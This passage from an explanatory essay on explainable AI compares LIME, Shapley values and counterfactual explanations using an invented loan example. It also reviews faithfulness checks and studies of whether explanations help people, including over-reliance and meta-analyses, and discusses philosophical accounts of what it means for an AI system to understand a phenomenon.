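The proof doesn't determine which reference to use. If the reference is a customer who earns £36,000 and owes £3,000, and so scores 33, the same arithmetic attributes 11 points of the gap to income and 14 to debt, which reverses their order. Neither result shows the one-third rule, because the calculation splits the rule's ten points equally between income and debt.

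The number of groups of features doubles with each extra feature, so for larger models SHAP has to estimate the values. Some common shortcuts assume that features are independent of each other, so they can run the model on combinations that hardly any real person has.

### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs, ideally the smallest one, that would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have been offered one on £45,000. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and argue that none of these aims requires an account of the system's internal logic.

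The invented lender could tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had owed £2,000 less. Her debt would then be exactly a third of her income, and she would score 30 − 10 = 20 points. It could also tell her that she needed to earn £6,000 more. Of these two single-figure changes, the change to her debt is smaller.

This counterfactual explanation is the most useful answer so far for someone who wants a loan, but it doesn't show how the model reached the score or how much each feature counted. The "smallest" change also may not be the easiest to make. Rudin imagines a refused applicant who could get the loan either by cutting her debt by $5,000 and increasing her savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 a week more. Which is easier depends on her circumstances, and the lender probably doesn't know them. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals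 for much the same reason.

They also point out that a counterfactual describes what the decision-maker believes, which may be false. In their example, somebody thinks a man is more trustworthy because he is a Capricorn. Telling the man that he would have been trusted less if he had been born under another sign would be faithful to the decision, but he would learn nothing about trustworthiness.

### One refusal, several explanations

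Suppose the applicant asks whether her income or her debt did more to lose her the loan.

| Method | Setting | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Copies within £1,000 | Equal, pound for pound |
| LIME | Nine spread-out copies | Debt, pound for pound |
| Shapley values | Reference customer earns £45,000 and owes £6,000 | Income, by 20 points to 11 |
| Shapley values | Reference customer earns £36,000 and owes £3,000 | Debt, by 14 points to 11 |
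| Counterfactual | One figure changes | Debt, because a smaller change is enough |

None of these answers contains a mistake. They differ because each combination of method and setting measures something slightly different, and "did more" could refer to any of these measurements. An applicant who received only one answer wouldn't know that. A lender that didn't want to discuss its one-third rule could choose a method that hides the rule and still say nothing false.

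Such disagreements also happen with real systems. The philosopher Will Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, cites a finding by Krishna and colleagues that explanation methods often disagree. For instance, LIME and SHAP may pick different features as the most important for the same decision.

### Checking whether an explanation is faithful

A real black box has no published rule to compare an explanation with. Researchers often check whether the explanation's simple model gives the same outputs as the black box, but two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so their model could have matched the scores even if COMPAS used only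 age and criminal history.

Another check is to change a feature that the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. This tests the black box directly. However, a photograph with a grey square over part of it may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output could change because of the square itself rather than because the feature is hidden.

A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. A map that depends on that learning should change a great deal.

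Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the output, changed substantially, as did those from a method called GradCAM. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, hardly changed. They also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without having learned anything.

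With two other methods, people could still make out a bird in the maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, although the pattern of positive and negative values had broken down almost at once. So looking at a map is a poor way to judge it.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images. The networks memorised the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which could easily have looked like a sensible explanation. The researchers compare the test to giving CT scans random diagnoses. If the explanations stay the same, they can't be explaining how the scans relate to the right diagnoses.

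Later work complicated these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the researchers had a good idea of which part of the image each map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test, so a method's result depends partly on the images and the task. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that explanations from DeepLift SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, do change when the weights are randomised.

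*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the 2018 test to HiT, an image classifier designed to be readable patch by patch. Randomising the weights changed HiT's maps considerably, although one of the two measures showed more similarity than the other. Failing the test is good evidence against a map, but passing it only shows that the map depends on the weights in some way. The paper therefore goes too far in taking the low similarity to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

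The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that checking whether explanations are faithful also remains an open problem for language models. Newer approaches, such as tracing a network's internal circuits or asking a model to explain itself, need checking too.

### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of relying on post hoc explanations.

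Any post hoc explanation method for a black box must be wrong in some cases, since a perfect one would make the black box unnecessary. If the method is right 90% of the time, users don't know which 10% of its explanations are wrong.

Even a correct explanation can leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

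People also have to combine a score with other information they have. COMPAS scores don't depend on how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They could see it at once in a points table. A short table also gives clerks fewer chances to make a mistake. If they get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all forms with 130 entries will contain an error.

Rudin argues that choosing a readable model does not generally mean giving up accuracy, at least for data in tables whose columns mean something. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team instead entered a readable additive model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed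 set of data. Readable models helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved the predictions by much more.

She also offers a theoretical reason to expect this. If many different models fit a set of data about equally well, at least one of them is likely, though not guaranteed, to be simple and readable.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate a readable model would be. She accepts that readable models take more effort and expertise to build, and that companies profit from secret ones.

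### Can a false model explain a true one?

Fleisher defends post hoc explanations, using LIME as his main example. He accepts that LIME's simple model works differently from the black box and sometimes gives a different output. But, like Páez, he argues that these differences don't prevent it from giving people substantial understanding, because scientists regularly learn from false models.

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its quantity and temperature. It treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract one another. A more complicated equation is more accurate, but students who learn the simple law still learn something real about gases. To explain why vampire bats share food, biologists use a model in which the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are far from true, but they help isolate the long-term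 benefit of returning favours.

Fleisher thinks LIME simplifies in the same useful ways. It replaces a calculation that nobody can follow with one that people can do on paper. It sets the weight of unimportant features to zero, so people know they can ignore them. And it focuses on small changes, since a loan applicant is most likely to be able to make those.

He claims that nothing about post hoc explanation rules out success in principle, not that current methods usually succeed. Explanations should meet the same standards as scientific models, including making accurate predictions, and he accepts that many may not do so yet.

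That seems right, but the invented lender shows how a simplification can fail. The applicant has 8 points and needs 12 more. According to LIME's first explanation, each £1,000 of debt lowers her score by one point, so she would have to pay off all £12,000. In fact, paying off £2,000 would be enough. The explanation is simple, concentrates on small changes and is perfectly accurate for every copy that LIME tried, yet it is badly wrong about how much debt she needs to pay off, which is what she most wants to know.

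Physicists know roughly when the gas law becomes inaccurate, but the applicant doesn't know that LIME's explanation becomes inaccurate once her debt falls to a third of her income. The lender could find this limit by testing the explanation's predictions on changes she might make.

Sometimes the simplification removes what a person is asking about. A defendant who wants to know whether a program uses race can't find out from a simpler model that uses criminal history in place of race, even if the two models' scores match closely. Fleisher would probably agree, since he holds that a person who is owed reasons for a decision must be given the actual reasons.

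Average accuracy can also hide a failure. An explanation of the sepsis model might be right for nine patients in ten, but the doctor needs to know whether it is right for the patient in Bed 4. The hospital can test the explanation on copies of that patient's record. Finding out whether the doctor would then make better decisions would require experiments with people.

Fleisher agrees with Rudin that there is strong reason to choose a readable model wherever it is about as accurate as a black box. They differ mainly over how often that happens. Fleisher points to image recognition and translation, where many developers believe that neural networks are clearly more accurate. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had never come across a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, but much of her experience was with records in tables. She proposes requiring organisations to report the accuracy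 of the best readable model they could build, which would make it easier to tell how far her experience holds for medical scans and written notes.

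## How can we tell whether people understand an AI system's decisions?

Even a faithful explanation may not help a doctor understand an AI system's decision, so researchers also need to find out what people learn from it. A hospital that adds explanations to its sepsis alerts could measure four things to see whether the explanations work, but a good result on any of them could be misleading.

| What the hospital measures | What it asks the doctor | How a good result could mislead |
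|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Was the explanation clear and complete? | She may like a false explanation |
| Mental model | How does the system arrive at a score? | She may describe it well but make no use of that on a busy ward |
| Prediction | What score will this new patient get? | She may correctly predict a wrong score |
| Joint performance | Which of these patients have sepsis? | She may simply accept every score from a system that is usually right |

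In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), who worked on the psychology of explanation for DARPA's programme, set out ways to measure users' satisfaction, mental models, trust and performance. They hypothesised that a good explanation satisfies users and gives them a good mental model, which leads them to trust the system appropriately and perform well with it. Experiments have since found cases where these links do not hold.

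### Asking people whether they understand

The easiest method is a questionnaire. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system. On their scale, users rate, for example, whether an explanation has enough detail, seems complete, or lets them judge when to trust the tool.

To test the scale, eight students and junior researchers rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control in cars. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30. But the bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and false statements, so they were easy to mark down. A clear, detailed but false explanation would be a harder test.

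For example, the refused loan applicant might give LIME's first explanation the highest rating because it is short, clear and about her, even though it would mislead her about how much debt she has to pay off.

People also overestimate their understanding of ordinary things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). People in their studies rated how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, then tried to write out step by step how some of them worked. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower. They were less overconfident about facts, such as the names of capital cities, and about the plots of films.

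Rozenblit and Keil suggested that this happens partly because people can often work out how a device functions while looking at it, and they mistake this for knowledge in their heads. An explanation on a screen could easily have the same effect. The doctor can see which readings raised the score for Bed 4, so she feels she understands the system, but she may have little idea how it will score the next patient.

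In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in explainable AI. They gave people without technical training SHAP explanations of single decisions and left them to work out how the model behaved in general. A supervised study had 40 participants, and an unsupervised one had 107 crowdworkers. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding.

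A questionnaire given straight after an explanation will tend to overstate how much people have understood. Hoffman and colleagues note that asking people to explain the system themselves can correct this, so the order of the questions matters. It would be sensible to ask people to explain the system before they rate their understanding, or to ask for a rating both before and after they explain it and report the drop.

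Questionnaires are still common. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, cite an earlier review of user studies in which the questions were mainly about transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. The answers are useful to a company that wants people to adopt its product, but they are weak evidence that people understand the system's decisions.

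### Finding out what people have learned

Researchers can study a person's mental model in many ways. They can ask her to think aloud as she works, draw a diagram, teach them how the system works, or find deliberate mistakes in an explanation.

Hoffman and colleagues show how to score a learner's explanation by comparing it with an expert's. They break an expert's explanation of cruise control into ten concepts (such as the car's speed), seven relations, and six complete statements (such as that the control unit calculates the speed). The learner's score is the share of these that also appear in her explanation. This method works for cruise control because engineers understand the system, but for a large neural network there may be no expert explanation to compare with.

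Not everyone needs the expert's account. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) borrow Todd Kulesza and colleagues' distinction between functional and structural mental models. Someone with a functional model of a light switch knows that flipping it turns on the bulb. Someone with a structural model knows about the circuit and can apply that knowledge to other circuits. A loan applicant who knows that less debt means a better score has a functional model of the lender's system. If she also knows about the one-third rule, she has at least part of a structural model.

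Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) write in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* that people can know that something is so or know how to do something, and that either kind of knowledge can be shallow or deep. One of their examples is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles". A beginner may be able to make it start at 77 instead. Noticing that the program will eventually print "1 bottles" takes a deeper understanding, and fixing it takes more skill. A researcher who asked only for the first change would learn very little about how well the beginner understood the program.

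People can have some of these abilities without others. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite having limited or even incorrect ideas about how it worked. In another, people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one method, at least until researchers have shown that good performance and a good mental model go together for the system in question.

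Prediction tests are quick and easy to score. Researchers show people new inputs and ask what the system will output. How well people can predict the output is called simulatability. But people can score well without understanding the system. If a lender refuses 90% of applicants, someone who predicts a refusal every time will be right 90% of the time. And if a medical system is usually correct, a good doctor can predict most of its outputs from medical knowledge alone.

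Asking people to predict a system's decisions reveals most about their understanding when the system is wrong, because when it is right they can predict its answer just by knowing the correct one. To account for this, the pneumothorax study in DARPA's programme compared how well radiologists predicted the algorithm's output with how well they predicted the condition itself. Hoffman and colleagues also advise asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it, which helps to distinguish knowledge from lucky guesses.

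### Real tasks, simple tasks and no people at all

Researchers also have to choose how realistic a test should be. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim describe three levels:

- **Application-grounded** tests involve the intended users and their real task. For the sepsis system, doctors would assess patients with and without explanations.
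- **Human-grounded** tests involve people but simplify the task. Crowdworkers might predict a model's output, or choose the better of two explanations.
- **Functionally grounded** tests involve no people. Researchers measure some property of the model or explanation instead, such as the number of rules in a list.

Testing explanations on the real task gives the most relevant evidence, but doctors' time is expensive and a bad explanation could harm a patient. Doshi-Velez and Kim think tests without people make the most sense when earlier experiments have shown that the property being measured helps people. For example, the short rule lists that CORELS produces are probably easier to understand than long ones, but counting the rules can't establish this.

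### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Many researchers assumed that people who could see how a model worked would know when to ignore it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York City apartments with a model's help.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some had a model that priced apartments using only their size and number of bathrooms, while others had one that used eight features. In both groups, some people could see the model's formula and others saw only its output. A fifth group had no model. The two models gave the same rounded price for every test apartment but one, so differences between the groups with a model came almost entirely from how the researchers presented it.

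After practising on ten apartments, participants went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of what the apartment had sold for. This let the researchers measure how well participants predicted the model's output separately from how accurately they estimated sale prices with its help.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what price the model would give. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. This fits Lipton's warning about unwieldy lists of rules.

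But on ordinary apartments, people with the simple formula followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did, although they would have estimated more accurately on average by copying its price exactly. They said they were slightly more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this had no visible effect on their estimates.

The most surprising result involved an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models add $350,000 for each bathroom and don't factor in the number of bedrooms, so they priced it far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't, even though seeing the $350,000 figure might have helped them notice the error.

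Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then looked for the cause:

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did seeing the formula make people worse at correcting the large error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US norm | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No significant difference |
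| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

People probably did not notice that the apartment was strange because the formula gave them so many numbers to look at. The fourth experiment supports this, since a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms removed the difference. In the first two experiments, people may also have stuck too closely to their own accurate guess of the model's inflated price.

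The harm from showing people the formula therefore seems avoidable, and the third experiment suggests that having them make up their own minds first helps. The participants were members of the public working on one kind of problem, so the results may not hold for specialists. Still, the people who were best at predicting the model were not the best at correcting it, which anyone who tests an explanation only by asking people to predict outputs could miss.

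### Explanations and wrong advice

Earlier studies often reported that explanations improve people's decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI systems in these studies were more accurate alone than the people they assisted. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% of the time with an AI system and its explanations, while the system alone was right 87.0% of the time. People improved by moving towards the AI's answers, and they would have improved more by copying all of them.

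Bansal and colleagues wanted a task that didn't reward people for blindly copying the AI. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers and chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 LSAT-style questions (the LSAT is the US law school admission test). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Participants could earn bonuses by scoring higher than the AI.

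Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation consisted of highlighted words or phrases, chosen either by LIME or by one of the researchers. For the LSAT questions, it was a short written argument for the answer.

People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations didn't improve accuracy further. On beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate. They were 89% accurate when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% accurate when they also saw LIME's highlights, which is not a significant difference. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

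Explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and LSAT questions when it was wrong. The average hid these opposite effects. The drop in accuracy is over-reliance, because many of the AI's mistakes on those tasks were on questions that most people could answer correctly alone.

For book reviews, however, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were so obvious that participants learned to be wary of it. Explanations therefore don't always cause over-reliance, which may be worst where errors are hardest to see.

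When the AI's confidence was low, the researchers also tried highlighting evidence for its second most likely answer as well as its first. People then agreed less often with the AI's low-confidence answers, but they weren't significantly more accurate overall, perhaps because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them which answer is right.

Participants liked this version, at least when a person had chosen the highlights or written the arguments. On beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for the LSAT. A company relying on these ratings would conclude that the explanations worked, even though accuracy did not improve significantly.

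Bansal and colleagues found no automatic method that could explain the AI's answers to LSAT questions, so one of them wrote a plausible argument for every option, right or wrong. These arguments could not be faithful explanations, because they had nothing to do with how the AI reached its answers. The LSAT task is therefore a good test of whether persuasive reasons lead people to accept wrong advice, but a poor test of whether people benefit from understanding an AI system. The highlights that LIME chose for the reviews are better evidence on the second question.

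### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment tested people alone, AI alone, and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference as a number of standard deviations.

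People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make its results worse (g = −0.54).

Two tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues cite from a single research group illustrate the difference. The AI was 73% accurate on both.

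| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. If so, when people use an AI to identify birds, knowing about birds may do more to prevent over-reliance than knowing about the AI.

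In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of experiments, neither explaining the AI's decisions nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. They suggest that researchers should pay less attention to both, which goes further than the evidence supports. The analysis grouped many kinds of explanation together and compared experiments that differed in other ways too, so the effects of helpful and harmful explanations could have cancelled out. It also measured only performance, so it can't show whether people understood the AI any better.

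A later analysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), found that participants mostly had no chance to learn when to trust the AI, something the average may have hidden. A typical study had a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and participants never found out which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with that kind of feedback.

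People working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone when they received explanations without feedback (g = −0.31), and better when they also received feedback (g = 0.30). However, this second estimate rests on only 24 of the 370 results, and its margin of error includes zero. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what happened.

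This idea is reasonable, but none of the studies tested it by giving feedback to some participants and withholding it from others. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their results are only correlations, and the experiment by Bansal and colleagues gives a reason to interpret them cautiously. Participants in that experiment got feedback after every answer, and those who had the AI's help outperformed both the AI and unaided people by just as much without explanations as with them.

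The idea also raises a problem for hospitals, because a doctor who treats a patient early may never learn whether that patient would have developed sepsis, whereas a crowdworker can find out in a second whether a beer review was positive.

### Explanations from language models

Most of these experiments used systems that sort cases or predict numbers. Language models write their own explanations, usually in fluent prose, and two studies from 2025 found similar problems with them.

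In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

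Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 people for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Explanations made participants rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

In both studies, the explanations mostly gave reasons for thinking an answer was true and didn't describe how the model had produced it. A reader might learn something about the subject of the question, but would learn about the model only indirectly, for example by noticing a contradiction. This resembles Bansal and colleagues' LSAT task, and the effect was similar.

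Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies. If the newer models make fewer mistakes, people will more often be justified in relying on them but will also get less practice at spotting the mistakes that remain.

### How often do researchers test explanations on people?

According to Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, hardly ever. They worked with a librarian for three months and counted in three steps:

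1. They searched the titles and abstracts in Scopus for terms such as "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning", leaving out reviews and papers that weren't in English. This found 18,254 papers.
2. They searched again for papers that also had a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". This left 253.
3. Three people scored each of the 253. They set aside 16 as off topic, found no human evaluation in 109, and found one in 128.

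Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%.

The second step makes this figure too low. The list of search words doesn't include "study", so the search misses papers whose abstracts mention only a "user study". For example, the abstract of Bansal and colleagues' paper describes "user studies" but contains none of the search phrases, so the search would count the paper as having no human evaluation, even though its experiment recruited 1,626 people. The search would also miss any paper that mentions its experiment only in the main text.

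Suh and colleagues reply that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7%, but their error could be larger than that. They cite a review by Meike Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five papers tested explanations with users. That review covered fewer papers but didn't rely on finding a phrase in the abstract, so its figure is probably a better guide for leading conferences. Even at that rate, most papers proposing explanations would never check whether anyone understands them.

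The third step of the survey may be the more reliable part, because people read those papers. The titles or abstracts of all 237 on-topic papers suggested some human involvement, yet 46% of the papers reported no evaluation with people. Some of these compared their explanations with labels that people had produced earlier, and others argued that their method was explainable by design.

Even the 128 that passed were often weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many measured satisfaction at best, because they asked participants little more than whether something was explainable, or had them compare the new explanation with an obviously bad one.

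### Explanations for developers, auditors and appeals

Some explanations serve purposes other than helping a member of the public make a quick decision. A developer may want to find a fault in a model, an auditor may want to know whether it uses race, and a refused applicant may want to challenge the result. An experiment in which crowdworkers given a formula misjudged the price of an apartment is not a fair test of these explanations.

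Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues agree, and their own work is an example. They came up with the three-bathroom apartment by reading the model's formula and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms. Finding that weakness in a black box would have taken much more work. The formula therefore helped the researchers find an error, even though it hindered participants who were trying to price apartments.

Ribeiro and colleagues provide some direct evidence too. They had crowdworkers with no training in machine learning use LIME's explanations to choose words for a text classifier to ignore, and the classifier then did better on new messages. They also tested whether explanations helped people notice that another classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

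Specialists can also misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two widely used explanation tools. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Suh and colleagues cite another study in which experts were vastly overconfident about their understanding of methods they had helped to design, so training evidently doesn't eliminate the illusion of explanatory depth.

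Each audience therefore needs its own test. Researchers could plant a fault in a model and see whether developers find it sooner with an explanation. They could give auditors two lenders' models, one with a hidden one-third rule, and ask which model has it. They could show applicants a file containing an error and ask whether correcting it would change the decision. Suh and colleagues allow one exception, for scientists who use explanations to discover principles that other experts can check directly.

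The experiments on wrong advice are directly relevant, though, to the doctor on the sepsis ward and to the overseers that Article 14 of the AI Act requires, since both have to notice when a system is wrong. They may know more about their subject than crowdworkers know about apartments, and Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest this would help. But the type of participant made no significant difference by itself in that analysis, so a hospital can't assume its doctors are immune to a convincing explanation of a wrong score.

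## What does it mean for an AI system to understand a phenomenon?

The hospital's evaluator wants to know whether the sepsis model understands sepsis. To test this, he first has to decide what would count as understanding, and researchers disagree about that.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two simple systems that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. LOOK-UP is a table of measured falls. EQUATION computes d = 0.5gt², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula leaves out air resistance, so it can be less accurate than the table for times in the table. In an imagined test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the distances right and EQUATION gets 76%.

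Two imaginary scientists accept these figures but disagree about which system understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP because it scored higher. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because it contains the relationship between time and distance, which is at best implicit in the table.

Running the test again wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the scientists differ about what a score means. Dr Benchmark thinks performing well is at least part of what understanding is, while Dr Decode thinks it is only indirect evidence of something inside the system. Chen and colleagues distinguish what constitutes understanding from what is evidence of it. Similarly, a positive virus test is evidence of an infection, but being infected means having the virus in your body.

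The difference matters when people apply a test designed for humans to a machine. A high score on a law exam is good evidence that a student understands the law, because students who score well usually have other relevant knowledge and abilities too. An AI system might get the same score without having these.

### Models and abilities

Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding a phenomenon means having the right internal properties, such as a world model (an internal representation of the phenomenon's structure). This explains what LOOK-UP lacks. But its supporters have to say which internal properties matter, and having them may not be enough. Chen and colleagues imagine someone whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. Most people would hesitate to say he understands the law.

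Dr Benchmark holds an ability-based account, on which understanding consists in what a system can do, whatever is inside it. But she doesn't have to prefer LOOK-UP, because she could count generalisation, or success on unfamiliar cases, as the ability that matters. Suppose the table has entries for falls of one, two and three seconds, ignoring air resistance. It has no answer for 2.5 seconds, whereas EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. A slightly better table could come close by averaging its two nearest entries, which gives 31.9 metres, but it still couldn't predict a fall of ten seconds.

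On ability-based accounts, it is hard to say how much understanding to infer from success. If EQUATION does well in a vacuum, does it understand falling objects in general, or only objects falling in a vacuum? It would be badly wrong about a feather in air. More tests can help settle the question, but any description of an ability covers cases that nobody has tested. This is one reason even someone who cares only about abilities may want to look inside a system.

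### History and experience

Some philosophers add a requirement about how a system acquired its model or ability. Chen and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". The number means nothing by itself, but the training images in that class showed strawberries. This history is a reason to say that the system recognises strawberries and not just certain shapes and colours.

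In another of their examples, an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex from many conversations. It has never met a different patient, Alex B., but conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same state. It seems natural to say that the system understands Alex and not Alex B., yet it would respond to Alex B. just as well. A system's history therefore seems more useful for deciding whom or what it understands than for deciding how well it understands them.

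LOOK-UP has one advantage if its entries came from real measurements, because they then connect it to actual objects falling through air, which EQUATION leaves out. But its understanding would still be very narrow.

Other philosophers think that some understanding requires experience. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is," she means that her daughter hasn't experienced love, not that she can't define the word. Chen and colleagues find this idea most plausible for understanding other people, such as someone who is grieving. The idea doesn't help us choose between LOOK-UP and EQUATION, and researchers have no accepted way of measuring experience. Experience might also cause understanding rather than be part of it, if feeling love is the only way to form a good model of love.

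### A definition in symbols

The four tests that Bieger and Thórisson proposed in 2017 rest on a definition from the year before, which Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, in *About Understanding* (2016), wrote in the language of sets. W is the world, and a phenomenon, Φ, is a part of it:

- **Elements:** Φ contains elements φ₁, φ₂, … φₙ, which can be objects, processes or any other parts.
- **Relations:** R ⊆ 2^W × 2^W. R contains the relations that involve Φ, such as causes and part–whole relations. 2^W means every possible group of things in the world, so a relation can link one group of things to another.
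- **Inward relations:** Rᵢₙ = R ∩ (2^Φ × 2^Φ). These link elements of Φ to each other.
- **Outward relations:** Rₒᵤₜ = R \ Rᵢₙ. These are all the others, which link Φ to the rest of the world.

M is the set of models that an agent has of a phenomenon Φ. The degree to which the agent understands Φ depends on how complete M is (how many of Φ's elements it represents) and how accurately it represents the relevant ones.

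A refrigerator is a simple example. Its elements include a thermostat, a compressor, a cold coil inside, a hot coil at the back, and the air around the food. When that air warms up, the thermostat starts the compressor, which moves heat from the cold coil to the hot coil, and the cold coil cools the air. These are inward relations. An outward relation links the hot coil to the kitchen, where the heat ends up.

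Suppose an AI system has all the inward relations right, but its models wrongly show the refrigerator's hot coil releasing heat outdoors, as an air conditioner's does. It correctly predicts that the compressor will run longer if someone chooses a colder setting. Then, on a hot day, someone leaves the refrigerator door open to cool the kitchen. The refrigerator removes 200 watts of heat from the air in front of it and uses 100 watts of electricity. The AI system predicts that the kitchen will lose 200 watts of heat, but the refrigerator actually releases all 300 watts into the kitchen from its back, so the kitchen gains 100 watts.

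Thórisson and colleagues would say that this system understands the refrigerator's internals but not its relation to the kitchen. If Φ were the whole kitchen, the same mistake would be about an inward relation. Anyone who claims that a system understands a phenomenon therefore has to specify what the phenomenon includes.

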